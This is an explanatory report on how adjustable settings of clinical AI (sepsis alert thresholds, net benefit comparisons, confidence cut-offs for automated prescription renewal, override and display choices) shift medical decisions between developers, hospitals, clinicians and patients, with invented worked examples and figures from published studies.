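# Clinician Responsibility and Patient Autonomy in the Tuning of Clinical AI

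## Clinical AI settings and the people who depend on them

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned model to inform or make decisions about patient care. Examples include a score used to alert ward staff to infection, a program that reads mammograms, a chatbot that answers medical questions and, in the US state of Utah since January 2026, an agent that renews prescriptions. All of these have settings, which are features that people can adjust once the system is in use and that change what it outputs, withholds, routes or permits, often without changing the model. Because the outputs inform care, adjusting a setting can change who makes a medical decision.

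Suppose a hospital uses software to screen its patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts the ward when the score reaches 25. Staff complain about false alarms, so somebody raises the threshold to 35 without telling the ward. That night a patient's score climbs to 30 and stays there. Under the old threshold, the nurse would have received an alert and probably asked a doctor to look at the patient. The nurse gets no alert and, believing the threshold is still 25, has some reason to be reassured.

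The doctor on duty did not decide that this patient could go without a second look, because the system never prompted her to consider one. The person who changed the threshold never saw the patient and may not have thought of the change as medical at all. Yet the change works like a standing order not to take a second look at anyone who scores between 25 and 34. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, call this an "unclaimed decision", meaning a consequential choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public.

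The hospital is invented, but real hospitals have this power. Each health system sets its own alert threshold for the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical records software, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and otherwise left the choice to each health system.

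### Four kinds of system

A risk score condenses a patient's record into a number. Epic's current sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and by the company's count 731 hospitals were using the model in August 2025, as Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

Image-reading programs do something similar with scans and photographs. The Korean program in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* examines pictures of the back of the eye and gives a yes or no for each of three retinal diseases. Its cut-offs were set before the study, at levels meant to catch 99% of cases.

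A language model produces text in reply to text, so it can draft a note or answer a patient's question. Regulation varies widely across clinical AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Clinician in the loop* that diagnostic AI in radiology counts as medical device software, while emergency department risk scores are often local products that no regulator reviews, and the generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose tool that is also unregulated.

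A prescribing agent takes actions as well as giving advice. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes Doctronic, the Utah renewal service. Its chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send the order to a pharmacy. Doctors review every order in the programme's opening phase.

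### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration

Four statistical terms describe how well such systems perform, and figures for three of them are available for the Epic model. Tuttle and colleagues studied the model across 31,951 hospital stays in a three-hospital group around Boston. It ran in silent mode, computing scores on live data without showing them to anyone giving care. Patients developed sepsis in 1,049 of the stays (3.3%). The researchers then calculated how an alert at a score of 25 would have performed.

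*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Here it was 62%, or 650 of the 1,049.

*Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves alone. Here it was 87.6%.

*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it was only 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one, even though specificity was nearly 88%. Because stays without sepsis outnumbered stays with it by almost thirty to one, an error rate of 12% in the larger group produced roughly 3,800 false alerts, compared with 650 true ones.

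These figures count each hospital stay once, but ward staff see alerts as they occur. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the model's predictions hour by hour, the positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Anyone who quotes a predictive value for an alert needs to state the unit used to calculate it, such as hospital stays or hourly predictions.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them will have the condition. A score can rank patients correctly by risk without being well calibrated. Epic's sepsis score is not an absolute probability. A patient who scores 25 ranks above one who scores 20, but a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

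### Five settings

The *decision threshold* is the score at or above which a system issues an alert or recommendation. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* compares two ways of using a prediction. In one, a doctor learns that a patient's mammogram suggests a 65% chance of breast cancer and combines that figure with whatever else she knows. In the other, a threshold automatically turns the prediction into a decision. A sepsis alert falls somewhere between them. The threshold determines whether anyone gets an alert, and a clinician who gets one still decides on treatment.

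*Abstention* means that the system gives no recommendation on a case because its confidence is too low, and *escalation* means sending a case to a human who must decide it. A hospital can therefore adjust how unsure the system must be before it abstains and where the case goes next. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports that withholding an answer on a further 1.8% of scans cut the error rate among the classifier's remaining answers by 1.16 percentage points. That improvement requires almost no extra work if the withheld scans go to a radiologist who would have read them anyway, but it may not be worthwhile if each one means calling the patient back for another scan.

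*Refusal* is when a language model declines a request because of a rule or a trained policy, regardless of how confident it is in the answer. People easily confuse it with abstention because a patient may see the same message in both cases, such as "please speak to a doctor." Doctronic does both. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, its designers built it to pass uncertain cases to physicians, which is abstention followed by escalation. It also excludes pain management drugs, ADHD medications and injectables. The state's summary, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that the agent will not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan.

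A clearer medical history might resolve the system's doubt about a blood pressure tablet, but no information from the patient will get an ADHD drug renewed until somebody changes the rule against it. Such rules can come from a contract as well as from a developer. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Utah's agreement with another refill service, August AI, does not authorize the service to start a prescription or change a dose.

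*Display* covers who sees an output, in what form and at what moment. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found five common patterns:

- a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before going on, the commonest form of alert in practice
- a score on a chart or dashboard, for whoever chooses to look
- a worklist of high-risk patients
- a link to a ready-made set of orders
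- a message to a particular person or team

The same number can therefore appear in an alert that interrupts a doctor's work or on a page she never opens. In silent mode, she cannot see it at all.

An *override* is a human's decision not to follow the system's output, and the setting is how much work that takes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Following the tool may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing up the reasons, reassuring the patient, and accepting liability if the tool turns out to be right. A hospital can make overriding easier, or it can make it harder, for instance by adding compulsory fields to fill in. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, argues that clinicians must be able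 to override the system and that somebody must record and analyse the overrides, because a run of them may reveal a model error or a patient preference that the model leaves out.

### Tuning a setting and retraining a model

Raising the sepsis threshold from 25 to 35 is tuning. Each patient's score stays the same, and only the consequence of the score changes. Retraining fits the model to data again and changes its internal parameters, so the same patient may get a different score. Epic's customers can choose a threshold or have the model's predictors reweighted to suit their own patients. Wong and colleagues call this reweighting "fine-tuning", a confusing name here because it is a form of retraining.

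Tuning is the easier of the two to overlook because it may mean changing just one number. Yet it can change what a system is for. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* illustrates how one sepsis model can support different clinical strategies when only the threshold changes.

A threshold only makes sense for the model and the patients it was chosen for. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had fine-tuned the Epic model on their own records, yet the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A threshold borrowed from another hospital, or kept after the model is retrained, may therefore work quite differently than people expect.

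*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system whose software, during development, used a fixed alert threshold of 0.72 that nobody had derived from the model in use. On a calibrated score, this means no alert until the patient has a 72% chance of deteriorating within 12 hours. Deterioration followed only 4.4% of the time windows in the data, so just 621 of 160,748 windows reached the threshold. The alert caught 4.3% of the windows that preceded deterioration. The developers now derive the threshold from the fitted model and store the two together. The new threshold, 0.153, catches 35.2% of those windows.

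### What each party is supposed to do

The *clinician* weighs the AI's output, as one piece of evidence, against what she sees in the patient, then makes the decision and is responsible for it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Staff seem to hold a similar view. In the studies that *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reviewed, nurses and acute care physicians regarded alerts as a complement to their own work and placed final responsibility with the provider.

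A clinician can be responsible for a decision without making it, though. Nolla Health, whose app began prescribing acne creams and gels in Utah in October 2026, puts a clinician's name on every prescription although no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). At first, a physician checks every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. Once the app has treated 100 people, the physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have been sent. After another 400 people, the physician reviews only a monthly sample of at least 10%.

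The *patient* makes informed choices about her care according to her own values, including the choice to say no. Liu and Liu distinguish three powers she might have: influence over how an institution uses a system, a way to challenge a particular result, and a practical way to avoid the system. She may have one without the others. For example, a patient can turn down an AI tool in the consulting room and still wait in a referral queue that AI manages. The sepsis patient at 30 had no occasion to use any of the three because she did not know there was a threshold.

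*Qualified staff* are the people, other than the deciding clinician, whose training or licence a system relies on for safe use: nurses, pharmacists, radiographers and clinical safety officers. Much of their work is filtering the system's output. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes such filtering with a much simpler tool, a standard warning score for hospital patients. Guidelines call for medical escalation at a score of 5 or more, but hospitals may let senior ward nurses stand down an alert, for example when a treatment plan is already in place. Nurses can also escalate a patient who worries them at a lower score. They can therefore correct for the threshold in both directions, but they need to know what it is to do this properly.

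The *institution* chooses the system and its settings, checks them on its own patients, monitors the results, and changes or withdraws the system when necessary. It also decides whom to consult. In an eight-hospital group that monitors patients with wearable sensors, technicians in a central unit dismiss about half of the alerts and pass the rest to a nurse. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* reports that managers there reviewed the alert thresholds with frontline nurses, which is roughly what the invented hospital failed to do.

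*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association has proposed that developers share responsibility for clinical AI with hospitals and clinicians. The paper ties each party's accountability to what that party can know and control. On the night of the score of 30, the doctor and the nurse didn't know about the new threshold and had no control over it.

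A change of setting can also help one of these parties at another's expense, even when everyone does their job. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* simulates a breast screening service in which an AI image reader called Mirai rules out low-scoring mammograms, so no radiologist reads them. With the cut-off at 0.05, radiologists read 41,127 fewer cases and the service misses between 0 and 49 cancers, depending on the method of counting. With the cut-off at 0.20, they read 85,220 fewer cases and the service misses between 121 and 223 cancers. The radiologists gain time for other patients, but some women are diagnosed later. The study recommends neither cut-off. It provides a way to lay out the trade-off and leaves each radiology practice to decide how many missed cancers a lighter workload can justify.

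## Decision thresholds: when a risk score becomes an alert

A breast screening practice that weighs missed cancers against radiologists' time has to decide how likely a disease must be before acting on it does more good than harm, which is an old problem in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer published a formula for this threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, the threshold has since become a central concept of evidence-based medicine.

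### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, and no further test is available. The patient is either sick or healthy, and the doctor either treats or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation using two differences between these outcomes. The benefit, *B*, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The harm, *H*, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it.

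If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment has a chance *p* of producing the benefit and a chance 1 − *p* of producing the harm. Treating is the better choice when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%. The right-hand side contains only *H* and *B*, which measure how much the outcomes matter, not how ill this patient looks or how accurate the test is. Anyone who picks a threshold therefore takes a position on how much those outcomes matter, even if they never work out what that position is.

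Clinicians make the same comparison by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill and must be treated quickly. But a doctor would want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

An alert usually prompts somebody to assess the patient, which is a smaller step than treatment. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds that Pauker and colleagues set out in 1980: a test threshold, below which the disease is too unlikely to investigate, and a treatment threshold, above which a doctor can treat without further tests. A sepsis alert belongs near the test threshold. Its *H* is the burden of a needless assessment, such as a few minutes of a nurse's time and perhaps a blood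 test, and its *B* is what a septic patient gains from an earlier assessment. Because *H* is small, the threshold should be low. But if the alert comes with a ready-made order set that busy doctors tend to sign, *H* also includes unnecessary antibiotics, and the threshold should be higher.

*B* depends on what staff already know. If a doctor is already treating a patient for sepsis, an alert has almost no benefit. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the first version of Epic's model in two county emergency departments in Houston, at the threshold of 6 that Epic recommended. Among visits with both an alert and sepsis, about half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun. The current version seems to do better. Wong and colleagues found that, depending on the health system, its correct alerts came a median of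 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics.

Some alerts concern an event that treatment could still prevent, such as a second blood clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the original formula can then count the same event twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the value of the outcomes. For these cases, they propose a threshold equal to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) work through an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The threshold is 1% divided by 10%, so the drug is worthwhile for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart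 attacks, the threshold would be 5%. A hospital may therefore need to change an alert threshold when a treatment improves, even if the model and the patients stay the same.

### Net benefit and a worked example

The formula gives the right threshold for a known probability. Hospitals also need to compare whole alert settings, each of which catches some cases and misses others. Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit:

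net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p*ₜ is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which the decision-maker would act. Vickers and colleagues compare the last term to an exchange rate. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who would biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive prostate cancer treats one missed cancer as nine times as bad as one unnecessary biopsy. For that doctor, nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

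Take an invented ward population of 1,000 inpatients, 40 of whom have sepsis. The hospital can choose between two settings for its alert:

- Setting A has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, which gives 28 true alerts and 192 false ones.
- Setting B has a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 90%, which gives 22 true alerts and 96 false ones.

Moving from A to B misses 6 more cases and avoids 96 false alerts. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 patients of each setting, of assessing everybody, and of assessing nobody. Each column is for a decision-maker with a different threshold probability.

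| Strategy | Would act at 1% | Would act at 5% | Would act at 10% | Would act at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everybody | **30.3** | −10.5 | −66.7 | −200.0 |
| Setting A | 26.1 | **17.9** | 6.7 | −20.0 |
| Setting B | 21.0 | 16.9 | **11.3** | −2.0 |
| Assess nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Each strategy is best for someone, depending on how bad they consider a missed case compared with a false alert. The columns differ only in that judgment and use the same model, patients and error rates.

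The risk at which A and B are equally good can be found without the formula. Raising the threshold from A to B removes the alert for 102 patients, 6 of whom have sepsis, which is a risk of 1 in 17, or about 6%. Anyone who would want a patient assessed at a lower risk than that should prefer A, and anyone who would wait for a higher risk should prefer B.

A hospital that looked only at positive predictive value could miss this. The value rises from 12.7% under A to 18.6% under B, which looks like an improvement, but it describes only the patients who still get an alert, and the decision is about the 102 patients who no longer get one.

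The comparison also assumes that staff respond to every alert. If the extra false alerts under A tire nurses so much that they act on fewer than 22 of its 28 true alerts, A loses its advantage in cases found.

### One score in different hospitals

Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital cannot use *H*/(*H* + *B*) directly as the alert threshold. It first has to find out how likely sepsis is at each score among its own patients. Wong and colleagues examined the current version of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To compare the systems, they found the threshold score in each at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

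| Health system | Score that caught 60% of cases | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

If all four had used Epic's suggested score of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The other three would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alerts than the table implies.

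A hospital cannot fix all of these differences by moving its threshold. At the same sensitivity, Michigan's alert would flag about 17% of encounters without sepsis and Emory's about 6%. The model separates septic patients from others less well at Michigan, so it raises more false alerts there at any given sensitivity. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins before admission is easier to predict. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. MetroHealth's alerts were right more often than Michigan's, even though sepsis was less than half as common there.

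These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and the alerts were already live, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. The sepsis rate did not change after the new model came into use, which makes this less of a concern. The researchers did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

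One threshold can also work differently for different patients in the same hospital. In the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, a threshold of 25 would have caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in patients under 34. It would also have flagged about 32% of the older patients without sepsis and less than 1% of the younger ones. One argument for using a single threshold anyway is that patients with the same score get the same attention. But a hospital that quotes the overall sensitivity of 62% should know that the alert would have missed 35 of the 54 cases among its youngest adults.

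Hospitals can also cut false alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. More seriously, Tuttle and colleagues found that with an eight-hour mute, the model's ability to rank patients by risk hour by hour fell almost to chance, probably because an early false alert often silenced a later, useful one. Muting can therefore change which patients get an alert when they need it, even if the hospital leaves its threshold at 25.

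### Changes that nobody makes to the threshold

Researchers ran a commercial image reader called Mia on mammograms taken between 2016 and 2019 for breast screening around Aberdeen, Scotland. Mia gives each set of images a score between 0 and 1, and its manufacturer had already set the threshold for recalling a woman for further examination. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set, while the screening service itself recalled about 5%.

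The manufacturer then used a separate sample of local mammograms to set new thresholds, and Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%. But Mia also flagged fewer of the 303 cancers that the service had found, 277 instead of 298. The new thresholds eliminated 16,033 recalls, of which 21, or about 1 in 763, involved a cancer. By the reasoning of the sepsis example, only someone who would recall a woman at a risk below 1 in 763 should prefer the old thresholds.

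During the study period, the screening service also upgraded the software on four of its mammography machines, while Mia itself stayed the same. With one locally fitted threshold throughout, Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% on the old machine software and 23.8% to 38.6% on the new, roughly a threefold rise. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in much the same range. Reaching the overall figure of 13.0% required one threshold for images from before the upgrade and another for images from after it.

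Updating the AI can have a similar effect. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. The older version gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version did so for 93.5%. A clinic that acted on every 10 would therefore get a more sensitive alert after the update without changing its threshold.

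The newer version ranked patients better overall, so some of this is real improvement. However, the extra cancers were ones that radiologists had already found. Of the 200 cancers that the original screening had not picked up and that came to light between screening rounds, 90 scored 10 under the older version and 89 did under the newer one. If the clinic wants to catch what radiologists miss, the update changes very little. The clinic would also need to know how many women without cancer score 10 under each version.

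The bedside warning system with the fixed threshold of 0.72, by contrast, gave too few alerts. It gave an alert at some point during only 12.9% of the intensive care stays in which the patient deteriorated, even though the model ranked patients well enough and its probabilities were accurate. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* explains that the software's configuration wrongly described 0.72 as the best threshold by a standard measure. Such a failure is hard to notice because staff see only an absence of alerts, whereas a clinic in Aberdeen would have noticed within days that half its patients were being recalled.

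This evidence is all retrospective, and neither the mammography programs nor the bedside system guided care in these tests. It still shows that a hospital cannot assume its alert policy stays the same just because the threshold does.

### What a bare flag hides

A clinician who sees only "sepsis alert" does not know the patient's risk. The average flagged patient has a 12.7% chance of sepsis under setting A and an 18.6% chance under setting B, but the alert looks the same. It also looks the same whether a patient barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it. A doctor who would assess anyone with a risk above 3% can't apply that standard, because she isn't alerted to patients below the hospital's threshold and can't tell how those above it differ. Showing her the Epic score would help her compare patients, but she would still need local data to know what risk a score of 30 represents.

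The flag also depends on a value judgment. Whether a patient with a 6% risk is labelled "high risk" depends on how many false alerts someone was willing to accept to avoid one missed case, although the label looks like a description of the patient. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* illustrates this with a program that can send cell samples to an expert. At a threshold of 5%, a missed cancer counts as about 19 times worse than an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts as only 2.3 times worse. A pathologist who receives a flagged sample cannot see which weighting was used.

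Flags are still useful because a nurse with a dozen patients at three in the morning has no time to interpret a dozen probabilities, and a flag shows her where to go first. The hospital can keep the flag and still tell staff the threshold, roughly what risk it corresponds to locally, and how many false alerts to expect for each true one.

### Is a threshold a technical matter?

Much of the work of choosing a threshold is technical, and many people who build or run these systems would say it is a job for analysts. Finding the score that catches 60% of cases at Emory takes data and statistical skill, and a doctor's opinion about sepsis adds little. The Aberdeen recall rate of 48.3% was also a technical failure, and it had a technical remedy.

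Some developers choose the threshold that maximises F1, a statistic that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. This method produced the bedside system's newer threshold of 0.153. If the score is calibrated, that threshold implies that a missed deterioration is about 5.5 times as bad as a false alert. The old threshold of 0.72 implied that a false alert was about 2.6 times as bad as a missed deterioration. It is hard to imagine any intensive care doctor defending that weighting. Catching 90% of the time windows that preceded deterioration would require a threshold of 0.023, which implies that a missed window is about 42 times as bad as a false alert. All three thresholds contain a value judgment, and choosing one by maximising F1 sets that judgment without consulting anyone.

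Even a 50% threshold reflects a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a paper on a test for the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA, uses 50% as a "neutral" reference point for reporting results and explains that this weighs a missed MRSA infection and a false MRSA result equally. That may be convenient for comparing tests, but a doctor choosing antibiotics could reasonably think one mistake much worse than the other.

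Measuring *H* and *B* would help set thresholds, but it could not remove opinion entirely. If a trial showed that earlier alerts did not improve survival, *B* would shrink and thresholds should rise. However, the bedside system's developer, who tried a ratio of 5 to 1 as an illustration, knew of no empirical estimate of the real ratio for such alerts. Some factors are also hard to quantify. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high inherited risk of breast cancer who is considering the removal of both breasts. The psychological and social harms of that surgery differ from one patient to another.

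Sometimes the value judgment is easy. Vickers and colleagues stop their graph for prostate biopsy at a threshold of 20% because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. If one setting has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range, people who disagree about values can still agree on the setting. In the invented ward they can't, because someone who would assess patients at 5% should choose A, someone who would wait until 10% should choose B, and both views are defensible. More data about the model's accuracy would not settle the disagreement, so an analyst who chooses the setting is making a clinical decision about 102 patients.

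### For and against local adjustment

The main argument for letting each hospital adjust its own threshold is the evidence that a single number does not work everywhere. With scores as far apart as Michigan's and Emory's, a uniform national threshold would produce very uneven care. The burden of a false alert also varies. A ward with a spare nurse can check a patient in minutes, while a crowded emergency department may have to take a doctor away from someone sicker. Ostermayer and colleagues go further and suggest testing different thresholds for nurses and doctors.

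One of the four main objections is that many hospitals have too few cases to set a threshold reliably. With 40 septic patients, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is nearly the whole gap between settings A and B. In Aberdeen, the researchers had to supply 35 more cancer cases to stabilize the threshold for the upgraded machines.

Local data can also mislead. Once an alert is live, it affects which patients get tests and treatment, so a hospital that resets its threshold using records from that period may be partly measuring the alert's own effects.

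The third objection concerns the pressures on whoever changes the threshold. Staff notice false alerts on every shift and complain about them. When the system gives no alert for a patient who later becomes septic, few people will trace the delay to the threshold. A hospital that responds only to complaints will tend to raise its threshold, and patients with the same risk will get an alert in one hospital and none in another.

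Adjusting a threshold can distract from a poor model. Wong and colleagues found that the current Epic model outperformed the first version at every threshold in all four health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, and they could probably gain more by replacing it than by adjusting its threshold.

These objections are stronger against some adjustments than others. A hospital may change the threshold to keep the same policy, as the Aberdeen researchers did when they gave the upgraded machines a separate threshold. This requires good local data but not a new view of how bad a missed case is. A hospital may also change the threshold because it now accepts more missed cases in return for fewer false alerts. That can be justified if, for example, false alerts are keeping nurses from sicker patients, but somebody with clinical authority should say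 that the hospital is making this trade and state how many more cases it expects to miss.

The threshold *H*/(*H* + *B*) does not depend on how common the event is locally, because the formula contains no event rate. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 or to reach a given sensitivity does depend on it. The bedside monitoring paper does not separate these cases when it says that the right threshold depends on how common the event is locally. If two hospitals have calibrated scores and weigh the harms in the same way, they should act at the same probability, however many alerts that produces. If two hospitals with calibrated scores use different probability thresholds, they weigh the harms differently, or at least one of them has never worked out how it weighs them.

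## Abstention and escalation: which cases reach a human

A sepsis alert prompts a clinician to look at a patient, but Utah's prescription renewal agent may eventually send renewals to pharmacies before any clinician has looked at them. Somebody has to decide which requests it may handle without prior review. The usual method is *selective prediction*, in which software handles the cases where its confidence is high and leaves the rest to people.

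### How selective prediction works

For each request, the software produces an answer (renew or do not renew) and a confidence, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It acts on the answer if the confidence is at or above a cut-off that somebody has chosen. Otherwise it abstains, and the case goes to a clinician if the designers have arranged for one. Some systems cannot abstain. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found no abstention mechanism in four widely cited medical models already in use.

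A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 renewal requests and can choose between two cut-offs. An error here means a wrong answer, such as renewing a drug that the patient should have stopped taking.

| | Cut-off 0.95 | Cut-off 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled automatically | 600 | 800 |
| Mean confidence among them | 0.98 | 0.965 |
| Expected errors among them | 12 | 28 |
| Requests that clinicians review | 400 | 200 |

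If the software is calibrated, answers with a mean confidence of 0.98 are wrong 2% of the time, so the expected number of errors in 600 answers is 12. The 28 errors at the lower cut-off are calculated the same way.

Lowering the cut-off halves the number of requests clinicians review and raises the error rate among automated requests from 2% to 3.5%. However, the error rate among the 200 requests that no longer reach a clinician is 8%, or 16 errors.

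Clinicians would get some of those 200 wrong too. Let *E* be the harm of an error, *R* the cost of a review (including the patient's wait), and *h* the share of such cases that a clinician gets wrong. Acting automatically on a case with confidence *c* has an expected cost of (1 − *c*) × *E*. Escalating it costs *R* + *h* × *E*. Automation is the better choice when

*c* > 1 − *h* − *R*/*E*

If clinicians get 3% of these cases wrong, a cut-off of 0.95 suits someone who thinks an error is 50 times as bad as a review, and a cut-off of 0.90 suits someone who thinks it is about 14 times as bad. Choosing a cut-off therefore involves a value judgment, as choosing an alert threshold does. The cut-off should also depend on the drug, because a mistaken renewal of vitamin D usually does little harm, while a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

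### When the confidence is wrong

Every figure in the table assumes that the software is calibrated. If it is overconfident, and its answers with a mean confidence of 0.98 are right only 93% of the time, the clinic gets 42 errors among the 600 automated requests. Under selective prediction, no clinician sees these errors, because requests the software is confident about are not sent to one. A clinician using an advisory tool considers every case and may notice a mistake. LaRocco and colleagues note that neural networks are often miscalibrated and that language models in particular tend to be overconfident.

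If errors do become rarer as confidence rises, a hospital can correct some of this by checking the software against local records, as it would a sepsis score, and then moving the cut-off.

Software can be well calibrated on average and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose 60 of the 600 patients have kidney disease, and the software gets 11% of their requests wrong, compared with 1% for the other 540. It makes about 7 errors in the first group and 5 in the second, for a total of 12, as it predicted. If it had reported a confidence of 0.89 for the kidney patients, either cut-off would have sent them all to a clinician.

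Calibration alone is not enough to decide which requests a human should review. Software that is right 95% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.95 for every request is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate safe requests from risky ones, so any confidence cut-off would automate every request or none.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar patients

Software can have low confidence for two reasons. The case itself may be ambiguous, as when a patient has high blood pressure that any of three drugs would treat about equally well. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more training data would not resolve it. The training data may also contain too few similar cases, as when a patient has a rare metabolic disorder. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and more examples of such patients could reduce it.

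LaRocco and colleagues argue that the clinician should see different information for each patient. For the first, a list of the competing drugs is useful, and the patient's preferences may determine which one to use. For the second, the software has no sound basis for a recommendation, so the researchers would show only the clinical data. A recommendation might sway the clinician even though it would be little better than a guess.

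The distinction also helps a hospital decide whether to retrain the model. If escalations rise because of unfamiliar patients, the hospital may be treating a new population and may need to retrain. Retraining will not help much if the rise comes from ambiguous cases.

Real patients often present both kinds of uncertainty at once, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that software may not separate them reliably. More seriously, a model can be confident and wrong about a type of patient missing from its training data, in which case the cut-off does not catch the error. Restricting the software to a narrow set of drugs and patients offers some protection. The researchers accept that this is a sensible alternative, but they still want a signal of uncertainty for each decision, so that somebody can work out afterwards why the software acted.

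### What prescribers think

To find out whether clinicians want these safeguards, LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 prescribers in the United States, recruited through email lists at several institutions. Three quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were nurse practitioners. Most (86%) already used AI at work. The questions were about AI agents that prescribe without a clinician approving each prescription.

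Few respondents supported such agents. The most popular use was refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which 23.5% supported. Support was 14% for the same refills in patients with complex conditions, and 5% or less for new prescriptions and refills of high-risk drugs.

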